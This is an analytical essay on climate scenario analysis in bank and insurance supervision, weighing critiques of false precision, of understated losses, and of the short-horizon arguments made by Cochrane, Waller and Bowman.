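Lenders and insurers want to know the risk to particular places, such as a warehouse that might flood. Vendors sell them risk scores for individual addresses, some based on global climate models that divide the world into squares about 100 kilometres across. In *Business risk and the emergence of climate analytics* (2021), Fiedler, Pitman and colleagues argued that the models cannot support this use. AGCI's *Climate science and financial risk* summarises their reasons. The models are designed to estimate average changes over whole continents in the second half of the century, not conditions at a single site. Before about 2050, natural swings in the climate make it hard to distinguish a high-emissions future from a low one, and the simulation of 1-in-100-year events is not yet robust enough for most business decisions. The many digits in the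 models' output come from solving equations by computer and don't show how accurate the output is.

Kate Mackenzie, a co-author of the paper, said in Bloomberg's *Companies Are Rushing to Pinpoint Climate Risks, But It’s Often Impossible* that a hurricane is tiny and brief on the scale of the climate. Projections are robust for 2070 or 2100, but many investors look no further than the next few years. According to S&P Global, Fiedler and colleagues warned that poor use of the science can exaggerate a company's risk or falsely reassure it.

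Pitman and colleagues then tested whether a higher global temperature means worse extremes in a given place, as the use of NGFS scenarios for local risk assumes. There are physical reasons to doubt this. Warmer air holds more water, which alone would make rain about 7% heavier for each degree of warming. But warming also shifts winds and storm tracks, so rain increases by much more than that in some places and decreases in others.

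In simulations from 37 climate models for London, New York, Beijing and Mumbai, global temperature was only weakly linked to the heat of the hottest day of the year, accounting for at most 42% of the variation between results. For rainfall on the wettest day, it accounted for at most 8%, and in London the largest increases came under the lowest emissions. There was no link between global temperature and the strongest winds. For the rare downpours that matter most to insurers, some models projected more rain and others less.

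Pitman and colleagues acknowledge that a climate modeller could call this test designed to fail, because one grid square is smaller than anything the models are built to describe. They reply that financial firms already use the results at that scale or finer. The reply is fair, but the finding is narrower than it may sound. It shows that the change in London's storms can't be worked out from the temperature attached to a scenario, but it doesn't settle whether warming will make those storms worse.

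They recommend starting from the place instead. A catastrophe model begins with local records of storms and floods, which the modeller adjusts for a warmer climate. A "storyline" follows the consequences of one physically plausible event, such as a known storm with heavier rain. Both methods give a lender better information about its actual buildings, but the adjustment for a warmer climate still usually comes from climate models. Asaf and Werner point out in *Rethinking climate risk in financial modelling* that vendors may show their clients only one "scientific view" of the future, such as a single sea temperature for 2050. Both work on climate risk at Citigroup, one of the six banks in the Federal Reserve's pilot, though they wrote in a personal capacity. They criticise the pilot on the same grounds, because it tied its disasters to particular emissions pathways without considering the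 full range of uncertainty behind them.

### Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

The NGFS avoids one kind of false precision by not assigning probabilities to its scenarios. According to Carbon Tracker, a think tank, the NGFS suggests that users of its short-term scenarios who need probabilities consult experts or infer expectations of default from market prices.

*How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* (Rebonato, Melin and Zhang, 2025), from the EDHEC Climate Institute, part of a French business school, treats the lack of probabilities as a serious defect. It argues that investors cannot value an asset without probabilities, and that a supervisor needs to know whether a disastrous scenario is a remote possibility or a pressing danger. Users can judge a recession scenario against past recessions, but they have no such record for climate shocks, so they need more guidance.

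The hardest thing to estimate is how vigorously governments will cut emissions. Rebonato and colleagues use carbon prices to measure that effort and estimate a probability distribution in two ways. The first starts with 5,905 estimates by economists of the damage done by a tonne of carbon, which is also the tax they would recommend. These range from about minus $1,000 to $110 million a tonne, and a tax at the top figure would come to far more than the world economy produces. The researchers remove the implausible values or give them less weight, then shift the whole distribution down until its average matches what governments charge, on the grounds that politicians have ignored economists' advice for decades.

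The second route does not rely on the economists. It assumes only that the average carbon price matches the observed one and that the world will not spend more on cutting emissions than it can bear, with health spending as a guide to that limit. It then uses the maximum-entropy distribution, the one that adds the least information beyond those assumptions.

Both routes put median warming in 2100 at about 2.75°C, the chance of exceeding 3°C at around 35–40%, and the chance of staying within 1.5°C at a few per cent at most. Rebonato and colleagues concede that the first route needs "many and debatable assumptions" and take comfort from its agreement with the second. But the two routes are not independent, since they share the observed carbon price, the limits on spending and the same model of climate and economy. The observed price is also partly a judgement, because trading schemes cover about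 20% of world emissions and the researchers assumed 30% or 40% to allow for expansion. They report that halving or nearly doubling the permit price changed the results relatively little, which is reassuring about that one input. Even so, a band of 35–40% is surely narrower than the real uncertainty about politics over the next 75 years.

Venmans and Carr (2022) reviewed forecasts of emissions, technology costs and policy, and concluded that emissions far above current-policy scenarios, or far below the path implied by current pledges, are relatively unlikely. They used this conclusion to derive temperature probabilities for stress tests. Such rough odds seem defensible because they express what the evidence suggests about emissions and readers can dispute them openly. Without them, a bank that has to set an interest rate will use its own odds, which nobody else sees.

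Probabilities for temperatures do not give probabilities for losses. If a bank gives a scenario a 30% chance and estimates its loss at €72 million, the weighted loss is €21.6 million. If the true loss in that scenario could be anything from €19 million to €175 million, the weighted loss could be anything from about €6 million to €53 million, even if the 30% is exactly right. The risk of false precision grows when researchers combine probabilities with fine geographical detail. Schneider's *A Method for Reprojecting SSP–RCP-based Macroeconomic Damages*, also from EDHEC, fits separate damage estimates for more than 3,400 regions and weights nine scenarios to produce an expected loss for each region. A single number per region is convenient for an investor, but it hides the uncertainty in both the probabilities and the local damage estimates.

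### What ranges, sensitivity tests and rankings can repair

The simplest reply to the charge of false precision is to publish a range, which users can already do to some extent. Global Credit Data's *NGFS Climate Scenarios Q&A* explains that the NGFS provides low, median and high estimates of the damage from gradual warming. The NGFS provides nothing comparable for transition risk or individual disasters. Pui and colleagues propose filling part of the gap with bands that show how far results have varied between releases, scenarios and models.

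This would answer the complaint that readers cannot see the uncertainty, at least for parameters and the differences between existing models. But the models in use may all share the same mistake. Pitman and colleagues note that even the full collection of more than 50 current climate models covers an unknown fraction of the true uncertainty, and that using only a few of them makes the range look narrower without adding knowledge. A range that reflects the uncertainty may also be too wide to act on. If a supervisor is told that a bank needs between €9 million and €300 million of extra capital, it can do little except conclude that the method is not ready to set capital.

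Sensitivity tests are more useful to the firm itself. The bank in the invented example can change one input at a time and hold the others at their central values. The climate loss then runs from €24 million to €120 million as the fall in output varies, from €36 million to €144 million as the response of defaults varies, and from €54 million to €90 million as the share lost varies. The bank can do little about the damage function, but it can study how its own borrowers respond to a downturn, which would be worth the effort because the response of defaults produces the widest range. Changing one input at a time never shows the effect of several going wrong together, and it covers only the assumptions that somebody thought to question.

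A more ambitious reply is that supervisors should use the results to rank exposures and ignore the levels. In the example, suppose that for each point of lost output, the default probability rises by a fifth of its base value for steelmakers and by a twentieth for software companies. If the loans are otherwise alike, climate adds four times as much to the loss on steel, whether output falls by 3% or by 15%. An error that affects every borrower in the same proportion cancels out of the comparison. This is a good defence of broad comparisons, and it fits the view of Pui and colleagues that the NGFS scenarios are mainly valuable as a common benchmark for comparative analysis.

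The defence is weaker for finer comparisons, because errors specific to one borrower or place do not cancel. If the models cannot predict whether extreme rain will increase in London or Mumbai, they cannot be used to rank warehouses in the two cities by future flood risk. The six American banks produced very different estimates for some of the borrowers they shared, so they probably would not have ranked those borrowers in the same order. Ranking works best for broad comparisons, but a supervisor may not need the full chain of models for those, since it can tell from emissions that steel is more exposed than software.

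### Ordinary capital figures are uncertain too

Defenders of climate scenarios can also argue that critics hold them to a higher standard than the rest of supervision. Under Solvency II, an insurer must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. No insurer has 200 years of relevant records. If each year has a 0.5% chance of being that bad, a 50-year record has only a 22% chance of including at least one such year (1 − 0.995⁵⁰). The insurer therefore has to use a model to estimate how much it could lose in such a year, and supervisors accept the result as a basis for capital.

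This refutes the idea that a supervisor may use only figures it can check directly against experience, but it doesn't show that the climate figures are equally good. An insurer can use each year's claims to correct its model of ordinary losses, even if it rarely learns much about extreme ones. Nobody will be able to check an estimated loss for 2050 that way for decades. Insurers that use their own models for the capital requirement must validate them and get the supervisor's approval, while the Federal Reserve had to relax its validation rules to get climate estimates at all. Unlike an NGFS scenario, the capital requirement also comes with a stated probability, so a critic can argue that the supposed 1-in-200 loss is really a 1-in-100 loss.

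The comparison with ordinary capital figures therefore supports using a climate estimate as one input to a judgement about capital, but it does not justify reporting the estimate to the nearest million.

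## The case that the figures are too low

Some critics accept most of the false-precision charge and also doubt that the climate figures are right on average. They argue that the models leave out the worst outcomes, so nearly all the errors make the losses look smaller. On this view, someone who reads that climate change will cost a bank €72 million should worry less about the last digit than about whether the true loss is ten times larger.

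Actuaries, who estimate what insurers and pension funds will owe decades ahead, have pressed this argument hardest. It appears in *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios* (Trust, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), a report from the University of Exeter and the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA), the profession's UK body.

### Mild losses in a very hot world

Trust and colleagues reviewed climate results published by some large UK investors. One investor estimated that a world at least 3°C warmer would lower its returns by 0.1 percentage points a year, while an orderly transition would lower them by 0.2 points. Another expected to lose 0.4 points a year in a hot world, slightly less than in a disorderly transition. The investors warned that they had probably understated the physical risk.

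The sample was small, so it illustrates the problem without showing how common it was. Some other investors did find the hot-world scenario worst, with a loss of about 1% a year that compounds to about a third of a portfolio over 40 years.

Trust and colleagues traced the mild results to choices at each stage of the modelling. Researchers have studied high warming less than low warming. Firms make no allowance for the chance that the climate is unusually sensitive. The standard estimate is that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually cause 3°C of warming, but with an 18% chance of more than 4.5°C. Many of the economic models assume that people foresee the future perfectly, and show where the economy settles but not the upheaval on the way. The estimates of lost world output by 2100 that Trust and colleagues compared ran from 6% to 63%, depending on the damage function.

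### Why a smooth curve gives a small loss

Economists have often used a quadratic damage function, in which the share of output lost (D) grows with the square of the warming (T):

D = a × T².

Trust and colleagues quote estimates of a 2.1% loss at 3°C and 7.9% at 6°C, which follow this shape closely. The formula has no threshold, so it cannot produce an abrupt rise in losses at any temperature. Economists set the value of a from experience of fairly small temperature changes, then use the curve to estimate losses at temperatures no modern economy has faced.

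The actuaries propose a logistic curve instead. It starts almost flat, steepens, and levels off near total loss. The user picks the temperature at which the economy would be ruined. At 3°C of warming, the curve gives a loss of about 30% of world output if ruin is set at 6°C, and about 80% if it is set at 4°C. The table below uses simple logistic curves fitted to those two results, counting a 99% loss as ruin.

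| Warming | Quadratic | Logistic, ruin at 6°C | Logistic, ruin at 4°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 0.2% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| 2°C | 0.9% | 6.5% | 14% |
| 3°C | 2.1% | 30% | 80% |
| 4°C | 3.7% | 72% | 99% |

At 1°C the curves are less than a percentage point apart, a gap nobody could reliably detect amid ordinary booms and recessions, but at 3°C they are up to 78 points apart. Past losses can't show whether the quadratic curve or either of the logistic curves is right.

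The case for a steeper curve therefore depends on the risks that the smooth one omits. Trust and colleagues list tipping points, rising seas, mass migration, conflict and shocks to the food supply. They give the example of the roughly two billion people who rely on meltwater from Himalayan ice for drinking and irrigation, hundreds of millions of whom live on low-lying land that the sea may flood. A formula that links output to average temperature cannot represent migration caused by a shortage of fresh water combined with flooding from the sea.

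Some omissions bias the figures upwards. The NGFS estimates that Trust and colleagues criticised did not fully count adaptation, such as flood defences, which costs money but reduces damage. Clean technology may also spread faster than the models assume, as the actuaries themselves expect. These gaps seem unlikely to offset the loss of an ice sheet, so the actuaries are probably right that the figures are too low, though they may be wrong about how much.

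Even economists who work from historical data disagree about how long damage lasts. For the same failed-transition scenario, one damage function gave a loss of 10% of world output by 2100 and another gave 63%. The first assumes that heat lowers the level of output, while the second assumes that it also slows growth. The effect of slower growth compounds, so an economy that grows by 2% a year instead of 3% is 52% smaller after 75 years than it would have been, although it is also more than four times its original size.

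### Scenarios built for a different job

The omissions also affect transition risk. In *Toward a framework for assessing and using current climate risk scenarios*, a discussion paper from the UK Centre for Greening Finance and Investment, Baer, Gasparini and colleagues (2023) concluded that existing scenarios are probably near the low end of the plausible range for both transition and physical risk.

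Their explanation is that modellers built the scenarios to advise governments on climate policy, where it makes sense to look for the cheapest path to a temperature goal. But that path leaves out most of what hurts a bank. In the scenarios, workers move easily from coal to solar power, companies cut emissions as soon as a carbon tax arrives, and investors don't panic.

The journal version, *All scenarios are wrong, but some are useful* (Baer, Gasparini and colleagues, 2023), gives an example from the stock market. Gasparini had found that investors value fossil-fuel companies as if the transition will never happen, and green companies as if it will happen within 20 years. These valuations can't both be right, so one set of shares will probably fall sharply, but the scenarios of the time included no such fall. The NGFS's short-term scenarios have since filled part of this gap.

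"Near the low end" is a judgement, because nobody has a full distribution of climate losses to compare a scenario with. Baer and colleagues infer it from the kinds of trouble the models leave out. Those omissions are good evidence that a smooth scenario makes a poor stress test, but a supervisor can't use them to decide whether to multiply the losses by two or by ten.

### The actuaries' later work

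The IFoA turned the criticism into professional advice in June 2024 with *Climate change scenario analysis*, a risk alert to all its members. It warned that most widely available climate scenarios are not stress scenarios. It asked actuaries to work out where a scenario sits in the range of possible outcomes, and to tell clients if a realistic worst case could be worse than the standard scenarios suggest. Members are not obliged to follow the alert, but actuarial standards already require them to explain material limitations in their work.

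The IFoA and Exeter also continued their series with *Climate Scorpion* (2024), which considered whether the climate is more sensitive to greenhouse gases than scientists had thought. A 2025 report developed the idea of "planetary solvency", which applies an insurer's methods to the natural systems that people depend on. An insurer decides how much risk of ruin it will accept and stays within that limit. Altiorem's *Planetary solvency*, a summary of the report, describes a proposal for governments to set similar limits for the planet. An actuary at the UK's Government Actuary's Department co-wrote the report, so it had some official involvement.

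The next report, *Parasol Lost* (Trust, Bettis and colleagues, 2026), returns to climate sensitivity. Air pollution reflects sunlight and has hidden about 0.5°C of warming. Satellite data suggest that the hidden amount may be larger than modelled, in which case greenhouse gases warm the planet more than the recorded temperatures imply. The report concludes that warming will probably pass 2°C before 2050 unless governments change policy.

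The actuaries have also had to adjust their own figures. In 2023 they wrote that greenhouse gases had already reached double their pre-industrial level, but in 2026 they wrote that the level was "almost" double. In 2023 they also saw a case for at least a 20% chance that the world was on course for 5°C or more of warming, partly because of slow changes in ice sheets and vegetation. The standard measure of climate sensitivity excludes those slow changes, and even the warming it includes takes centuries to arrive in full. According to *Parasol Lost*, about two-thirds of that warming may appear within a century. Much of the warming in the 5°C case would therefore come too late to affect any loan or pension that exists today.

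*Planetary Solvency* (Jones, Bedenham and colleagues, April 2026) extends the criticism to how scenarios treat nature. It argues that the NGFS scenarios should not be the core basis of regulation and disclosure, because a scenario that ignores the loss of soils, forests and pollinators can mislead even about climate. For example, a policy of growing crops for fuel may look good in a climate model but destroy habitats that help to store carbon.

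### Do the larger figures repeat the fault?

The largest estimates come from *Recalibrating Climate Risk*, which the University of Exeter and Carbon Tracker published in early 2026. It drew on the judgement of more than 60 climate scientists, who came from 12 countries according to Carbon Tracker. Altiorem's summary of the report gives a recommended range for lost output of 44–88% at 3°C of warming, but elsewhere gives 43–88% for 3–4°C. These ranges are hard to reconcile, since an extra degree should add to the damage.

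A more serious problem is that the range of 44% to 88% may be too narrow. Altiorem also reports that uncertainty at 3°C can be fourteen-fold, and that more data alone would not reduce it. If the evidence allows a fourteen-fold spread, a two-fold range is too precise. Another problem is that the scientists are experts on how an ice sheet might collapse, but have no special knowledge of how trade, governments and banks would respond.

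The larger figures are also easily reported as forecasts. In 2025, Actuarial Post's *Current climate policies risk catastrophic impacts* reported that the global economy could lose 50% of GDP between 2070 and 2090 without immediate action. The 2023 report gives the same percentage and dates, but there they depend on a temperature of ruin that the user picks for the sake of argument.

It isn't clear from the percentage alone how bad a 50% loss would be. If the world economy otherwise grew by 3% a year, it would be about five times its present size by 2080, and half of that would still be two and a half times today's output. The actuaries plainly mean something much worse, since they write of economic "destruction" and doubt that growth would continue.

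A tail estimate can be more modest and more informative than the ruin curve, which gives no probability for its choice of ruin temperature. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress, put the average loss of US output in 2100 at 4%, with a 5% chance of a loss of at least 21% (CBO 2025). These probabilities depend on a model and may be wrong, and the estimates cover only one rich country, but readers can see how severe the bad case is and how likely the agency thinks it is.

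The actuaries can reasonably reply that they are asking whether society should risk 3°C of warming, and that the answer is no whether the loss is 30% or 80%. The University of Exeter likewise says that supervisors should aim for a financial system that can withstand destabilising outcomes rather than try to price climate risk precisely, and it warns modellers against single best estimates.

But the estimate, though it gives governments a reason to cut emissions, is little help to a supervisor deciding how much capital a bank needs. If world output fell by 30%, few banks would survive on any amount of capital they could realistically hold. A milder disaster would be more useful for setting capital. *Parasol Lost* cites a scenario from the Climate Financial Risk Forum, a UK group, in which climate and nature shocks shrink the world economy by 15–20% over five years. That is extremely severe,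 but it falls within the period that ordinary stress tests cover.

### Working backwards from failure

The actuaries call their ruin curve a form of reverse stress testing. They start from failure, as such a test should, by assuming that the economy fails at 4, 5 or 6°C, and then draw a line back to the present. But they don't identify what would go wrong along the way, and an ordinary reverse stress test is valuable mainly because the firm has to work out the causes of failure.

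Suppose a bank has lent €10 billion, loses 40% of any loan that defaults, and can absorb €500 million of losses before it fails. It fails if €1.25 billion of its loans default, which is one-eighth of the total. The bank can work this out without a damage function, then look for events that might cause that many defaults. If a fifth of its lending is to businesses on one flood plain, it would fail if five-eighths of those loans defaulted. A single flood might not cause that, but a flood followed by insurers leaving the area might. The bank can reduce this danger by lending elsewhere, whatever its probability.

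The exercise also lets supervisors compare banks. Other things being equal, a bank that fails when 5% of its loans default is more fragile than one that fails at 12.5%. But this comparison measures how much loss each bank can bear, not how likely climate change is to cause that loss. Two banks may also describe very different routes to failure, one plausible and the other absurd.

Narrative scenarios describe such routes in words. Trust and colleagues sketch one for 4°C of warming, a level at which insurance leaders have said most assets would be uninsurable. Without insurance, lending and investment dry up, and governments lose the tax revenue they need to pay interest on their bonds. So a pension fund that sold its property and bought government bonds for safety would still face losses. A model that estimates property losses and bond losses separately could easily miss this connection.

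Jones and colleagues also argue for narratives on statistical grounds, because a tipping point can split the possible outcomes into separate clusters. Suppose output falls by 10% if an ice sheet holds and by 60% if it collapses, and both are equally likely. The average loss is 35%, which happens in neither case, so two narratives describe the risk better than one number does. Jones and colleagues hope narratives will protect decision-makers from "false confidence" in models.

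Stories can create false confidence too, because added detail makes a story more convincing but less likely. If a story has five steps and each has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about a one in six chance of happening. A firm that wants a comfortable result can also write a mild story as easily as it can pick a mild damage function.

Supervisors can check parts of a narrative, such as whether the flood map is accurate, whether insurers have left similar places before, and whether the bank has found the loans that depend on insurance. They can't verify that the whole sequence will happen, but they can't do that for an NGFS scenario either. Comparing firms is harder if each writes its own narrative, so a supervisor could give them all the same one and ask each firm which customers would fail and what the firm would do at each step. The supervisor could then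 compare the substance of the answers, but couldn't rank the firms by losses. This approach would suit the Prudential Regulation Authority, which already prefers narratives for remote risks.

These criticisms are consistent with keeping the models. Baer and colleagues think flawed scenarios can still be useful if firms know the flaws. A smooth path to net zero may be a sensible central case for planning where to lend over the next decade, even though it is a bad test of whether a bank would survive a crisis. Firms can add the missing shocks, such as a jump in energy prices or slower progress on clean technology. Trust and colleagues also want to keep using the models, alongside narratives, to show the direction of risks and help rank them.

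A mild scenario can still be a useful test if supervisors give a fail more weight than a pass. A bank that gets into trouble under assumptions that are too gentle has a real problem. Passing shows very little, but a bank's board may be falsely reassured by it.

### Rules that need no loss estimate

Other critics think that better scenarios are the wrong goal. *Finance, climate-change and radical uncertainty* (Chenet, Ryan-Collins and van Lerven, 2021) distinguishes risk, where one can calculate the odds, as in roulette, from radical uncertainty, where nobody can because the event has no precedent and the outcome depends on how people respond. The paper classes climate-related financial losses as radically uncertain. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, had considered 222 emissions paths that keep warming to 1.5 or 2°C and 189 that do not, and none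 of these paths includes the effects on banks.

If they are right, supervisors who wait to measure the risk before acting will never act. Chenet and colleagues instead propose a "precautionary" policy. It combines macroprudential policy, which protects the financial system as a whole, with the precautionary principle, a rule in European and international law that allows action against serious harm before the evidence is complete. Chenet, Kedward and colleagues (2022) later developed the approach in a briefing for central banks and supervisors.

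Kalinowski (2022) applies similar reasoning to bank supervision in *The need for qualitative climate risk-supervision and a risk management*, a submission from the Veblen Institute, a French think tank. He recommends that supervisors use rules of thumb. They could start with the activities widely agreed to be the most harmful, such as coal-fired power and oil sands, and make banks hold more capital against loans that fund them. They could then adjust the requirement as they saw its effects.

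His model is the European Central Bank's response to the pandemic, in which the bank found a workable amount of asset purchases by trying one and watching what happened. On 12 March 2020 it announced €120 billion of purchases, which failed to calm markets. Six days later it raised the figure to €750 billion, and it raised it again in June and December.

The comparison is imperfect. The ECB saw within days that €120 billion was too little. A supervisor who raises capital requirements for coal loans would soon see whether banks lent less to coal companies, but might wait decades to learn whether the extra capital was enough to cover the losses. Kalinowski anticipates part of this objection and replies that by the time climate damage shows up in financial data, it will be too late to act. That is a good reason to start early, but supervisors would still need some estimate of the danger to decide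 whether the extra requirement should be 1% of the loan or 20%, as with the capital buffers in the NGFS's 2026 guide.

Precaution could itself cause a crisis if it led banks to cut off finance to energy companies too quickly, as the Bank of England's 2021 exercise suggested. A rule that starts with coal plants and oil sands limits this danger better than one that covers every high-emission industry, because banks can still finance a steelmaker's new low-carbon furnace.

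Kalinowski's own account of financial risk raises the hardest problem for the precautionary case. He points out that a polluting company with plenty of capital and a good strategy may profit from the transition, as many oil companies hope to by selling "the last drop". A loan to such a company could be safe for the bank. If so, the reason to require extra capital is the damage the company's emissions may do to everyone else, including other banks and their borrowers. The supervisor would then be using a capital rule to protect the financial system from climate change, and would need the legal power to do that.

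## The case that climate lies beyond a supervisor's horizon and mandate

Supervisors already have a legal basis for rules against bad loans, but a capital rule that aims to slow climate change needs one too. American critics say climate supervision has no such basis, and they usually combine two claims. The first is that climate change poses no material risk within the period a supervisor can act on. The second is that supervisors use the language of risk to make climate policy. Loan maturities and disaster losses are relevant to the first claim, while the second depends on statutes and on what officials do. Either claim can be true without the other, because a supervisor might sincerely overrate a small risk or use a material one as a pretext for a policy that no legislature has passed.

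### Five years or so

Cochrane (2021), an economist at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, made both claims to the US Senate's banking committee in March 2021. In *Testimony on financial regulation and climate change*, he accepted that climate change is an important challenge but denied that it poses any measurable risk to the financial system. By risk he meant events that nobody foresees. He argued that the system is in danger only when banks as a whole lose so much, so suddenly, that they use up their capital and their short-term creditors rush to withdraw.

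He argued that regulation can look ahead only "5 years or so", and that we know where the climate is heading over that time. The weather will still surprise people, but he said that even the biggest floods and hurricanes have had almost no effect on the financial system. Banks failed in 2008 because of mortgages from 2006, not bets on radio in the 1920s, and he argued that any trouble in 2100 will likewise come from investments banks make in 2095.

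When he gave the testimony aloud, he instead put the period at "5 or 10 years or so", according to the official record of the hearing, the Senate Banking Committee's *21st Century Economy* (2022). Ten years from 2021 extends to about the time of the abrupt policy change that the NGFS's Delayed Transition scenario places after 2030, whereas five years ends well before it.

In remarks added after the hearing, Cochrane wrote that a climate panic would require a loss of 10% of GDP, more than any scientific forecast for a century. He was wrong about the forecasts, since some of the estimates that Trust and colleagues later compared are several times higher. But those losses build up over decades, so they don't refute his main point, that a panic requires a sudden loss.

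Waller (2023), a Federal Reserve governor, argued in *Climate Change and Financial Stability* that financial stress begins when people do not get what they are owed, or fear that they won't. On this view, a risk threatens financial stability only if it is near enough to make people break existing contracts and large enough to damage the wider economy. He concluded that climate risks were not "sufficiently unique or material" to deserve special treatment.

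His argument rests mainly on two figures. The first is the average time American banks' assets took to reprice between 1997 and 2013, which was 4.23 years. A bank that can change the terms of most of its lending within five years has time to adapt to all but the most abrupt transition.

That average can hide long-dated assets. Suppose a bank holds 70% of its assets in loans that reprice after one year and 30% in mortgages with rates fixed for 12 years. Its average is 4.3 years, yet almost a third of its assets are locked in for more than a decade. A bank also remains exposed to a loan after it reprices. The rate on a 30-year floating-rate loan may change every few months, but it follows market interest rates, so the lender usually can't charge more if the borrower's street begins to flood. An average for all banks can also hide the exposure of a single bank. Silicon Valley Bank had failed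 two months before the speech, after rising interest rates cut the value of its long-dated bonds.

The second figure comes from the Federal Reserve's 2022 stress test, in which the largest banks absorbed hypothetical losses of $612 billion, including $98.8 billion on loans secured by property. The test's scenario typically assumes that property prices fall by more than 25% nationwide. The banks' combined capital ratio dropped from 12.4% to 9.7%, still more than twice the minimum.

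No American disaster has cost banks anything like that. Resources, the magazine of the think tank Resources for the Future, gives estimates of $76–131 billion for property and capital losses from the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires, and banks bore only part of those losses. In the Federal Reserve's later pilot, even the severe Northeast hurricane scenario barely raised the default probability of the average home loan. Waller seems to be right about large American banks over the next few years.

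### Small banks and short horizons

Both men were asking mainly about the financial system and the largest banks, but American bank supervisors have a wider duty. Section 39 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act requires them to set safety and soundness standards for every insured bank, including those whose failure would do only local harm.

An invented example shows how much size matters. A small bank has $50 million of capital and has lent $500 million, $300 million of it in one river valley. A flood causes 20% of the valley loans to default, and the bank loses 40% of each. The total loss is $24 million, nearly half its capital. A national bank with 1% of its lending in the same valley would lose 0.08% of its loan book.

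Nathaniel Keohane of the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, made this point to the Senate Banking Committee and singled out regional, community and agricultural banks. *Community banks need supervisors' help in assessing climate risk* (Stiroh, 2026) argues that small banks are uniquely vulnerable to local disasters and that supervisors should do more to help them. Stiroh is a former Federal Reserve official who co-chaired an international task force on climate-related financial risks.

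Waller cited work by Blickle, Hamerling and Morgan, who found that disasters declared by the US government had little or no effect on banks' performance. This is good evidence about the past, when most owners in exposed places could still buy insurance, but weaker evidence about places that insurers have left.

The climate principles that US agencies adopted in October 2023 applied only to institutions with more than $100 billion in assets. If local disasters are the main danger to banks in the near future, the guidance exempted the most vulnerable banks, because smaller banks are less able to spread their losses.

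Michelle Bowman, another Federal Reserve governor, voted against those principles and wanted small banks excluded from them. Now the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, she repeats her 2023 objections in *Statement on the Rescission of the Principles for Climate-Related Financial Risk Management* (Bowman, 2025). She objected that banks were told, without explanation, that their analysis might have to look beyond the usual planning horizon. She compared this with three existing rules: the yearly capital review of large banks looks two years ahead, a liquidity rule that checks whether a bank can raise enough cash in a crisis covers 30 days, and another liquidity rule, on stable funding, covers a year. She argued that long-term predictions are highly speculative and depend heavily on their assumptions, so they are of little or no use for managing risk.

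The comparison is weaker than it looks, because those rules measure how long a bank could survive a shock that has already begun. The 30-day rule doesn't mean that supervisors should ignore anything further ahead. They also examine how a bank decides to grant a 30-year mortgage, and that decision implies a view about the next 30 years, even if it is unwritten.

Bowman's remark about speculation is much stronger. The banks in the Federal Reserve's pilot looked only ten years ahead and still disagreed widely about some of the borrowers they shared. Her objection is a reason not to use a loss estimate for 2050 to set capital, but supervisors can still ask which of today's mortgages depend on insurance that might disappear.

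### How a distant loss can lower prices now

An asset can lose value before climate damage reaches it, because buyers pay for future income. Cochrane's example of radio stocks assumes instead that the loss arrives when the damage does. Suppose a building earns $50,000 a year after costs and buyers want a return of 5%. If they expect the income to last indefinitely, they will pay $1 million. If they come to believe that the sea will make the building worthless in 20 years, they will pay about $623,000. The price falls by 38% at once, even though the rent has not yet fallen, and a bank that lent $700,000 against the building now holds collateral worth less than the loan.

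Discounting also limits the effect. If the building becomes worthless only after 40 years, its price falls by 14%, which most mortgage lenders could bear. The fall endangers banks only if many buyers change their minds at about the same time.

Gregory Gelzinis of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, described a "climate Minsky moment" to the Senate Banking Committee. The phrase comes from a warning by Mark Carney, the former governor of the Bank of England, and refers to the economist Hyman Minsky, who studied how long periods of confidence end in sudden collapses of asset prices. In the climate version, new policies, cheaper clean technology or a change of mood among investors makes everyone sell the same carbon-intensive assets at once.

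Waller answered that markets are already adjusting. He cited research that found heat stress reflected in bond and share prices since around 2013, and other research that found banks lending less in areas more affected by climate change. If prices adjust a little each year, there is no sudden drop. This is a reasonable reply to the worry about sudden repricing, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that climate is immaterial within a bank's horizon. Banks that already lend less in exposed areas evidently think climate matters to the loans they are making now. Gasparini also compared fossil-fuel and green shares and found that not all the pricing is consistent, so a sharp correction is still possible.

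Cochrane was scornful of the idea that climate policy could be a source of financial shocks. He argued that anyone who expects a crisis must believe that environmental regulators would wipe out whole industries so clumsily that banks collapsed as they did in 2008. He said that if political risk counts, banks should also report what they would lose if the government broke up technology companies or changed steel tariffs. Waller added that governments can change course when a policy does too much damage.

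Governments can reverse climate policy, but reversals also cause losses. Resources says that the passage and later reversal of the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 law that subsidised clean energy, drove economic outcomes and added to uncertainty. A company that built a battery factory because of the subsidies faced transition risk from weaker policy. Cochrane had already said in 2021 that an honest assessment would include the chance that green investments were a bubble. He identified a real gap, because most transition scenarios test only for stricter policy.

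Climate change can cause bank losses faster through insurance, and Waller called this "a more compelling concern". Most property policies last a year, so a bank may grant a 30-year mortgage on an insured house and find after three years that no insurer will renew the cover. Gelzinis gave the Senate committee the same example. The bank can't then recall the loan, and the house loses value at once.

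Waller again cited the stress test, arguing that banks that can survive a national fall in property prices of more than 25% can survive a deeper fall in one region. That holds for a large bank with loans in every state. But prices usually recover after a recession, while the price of a house that nobody will insure may not. He also compared coastal cities that might empty out with Detroit, which lost two-thirds of its population after 1950 without endangering American finance. Detroit declined over decades, though, while insurers can leave a region within a year or two.

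### Why insurers are different

Cochrane, Waller and Bowman based their arguments on banks. In the US, states rather than federal agencies are the main supervisors of insurers, so the federal debate has largely left insurers out. But in the UK and the EU, insurers bear much of the formal duty to analyse climate scenarios.

A life insurer that sells a pension to a 65-year-old today may still be paying it in the 2050s. The insurer buys long-dated bonds, property and infrastructure to match that promise. It can change its investments but can't raise the price of a pension it has already sold, so a five-year horizon would leave out most of its business.

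Each year, a property insurer can raise its premiums or withdraw from a region, so the horizon argument is stronger for an insurer's solvency than for a bank's. But if the insurer withdraws, it passes the risk to homeowners and their lenders.

| Firm | Typical length of its promises and contracts | What it can change | Force of the five-year argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank | Deposits repayable at short notice; loans from months to 30 years | Terms of new loans; few terms of old ones | Strong for its survival, weaker for its longest loans |
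| Small local bank | Much the same | Much the same, but it has few other places to lend | Weaker, because one disaster can hit most of its loans |
| Property insurer | Usually one year | Premiums, cover and location, each year | Strong for the insurer, but its exit can hurt banks |
| Life insurer | Decades | Its investments, but not its promises | Weak |

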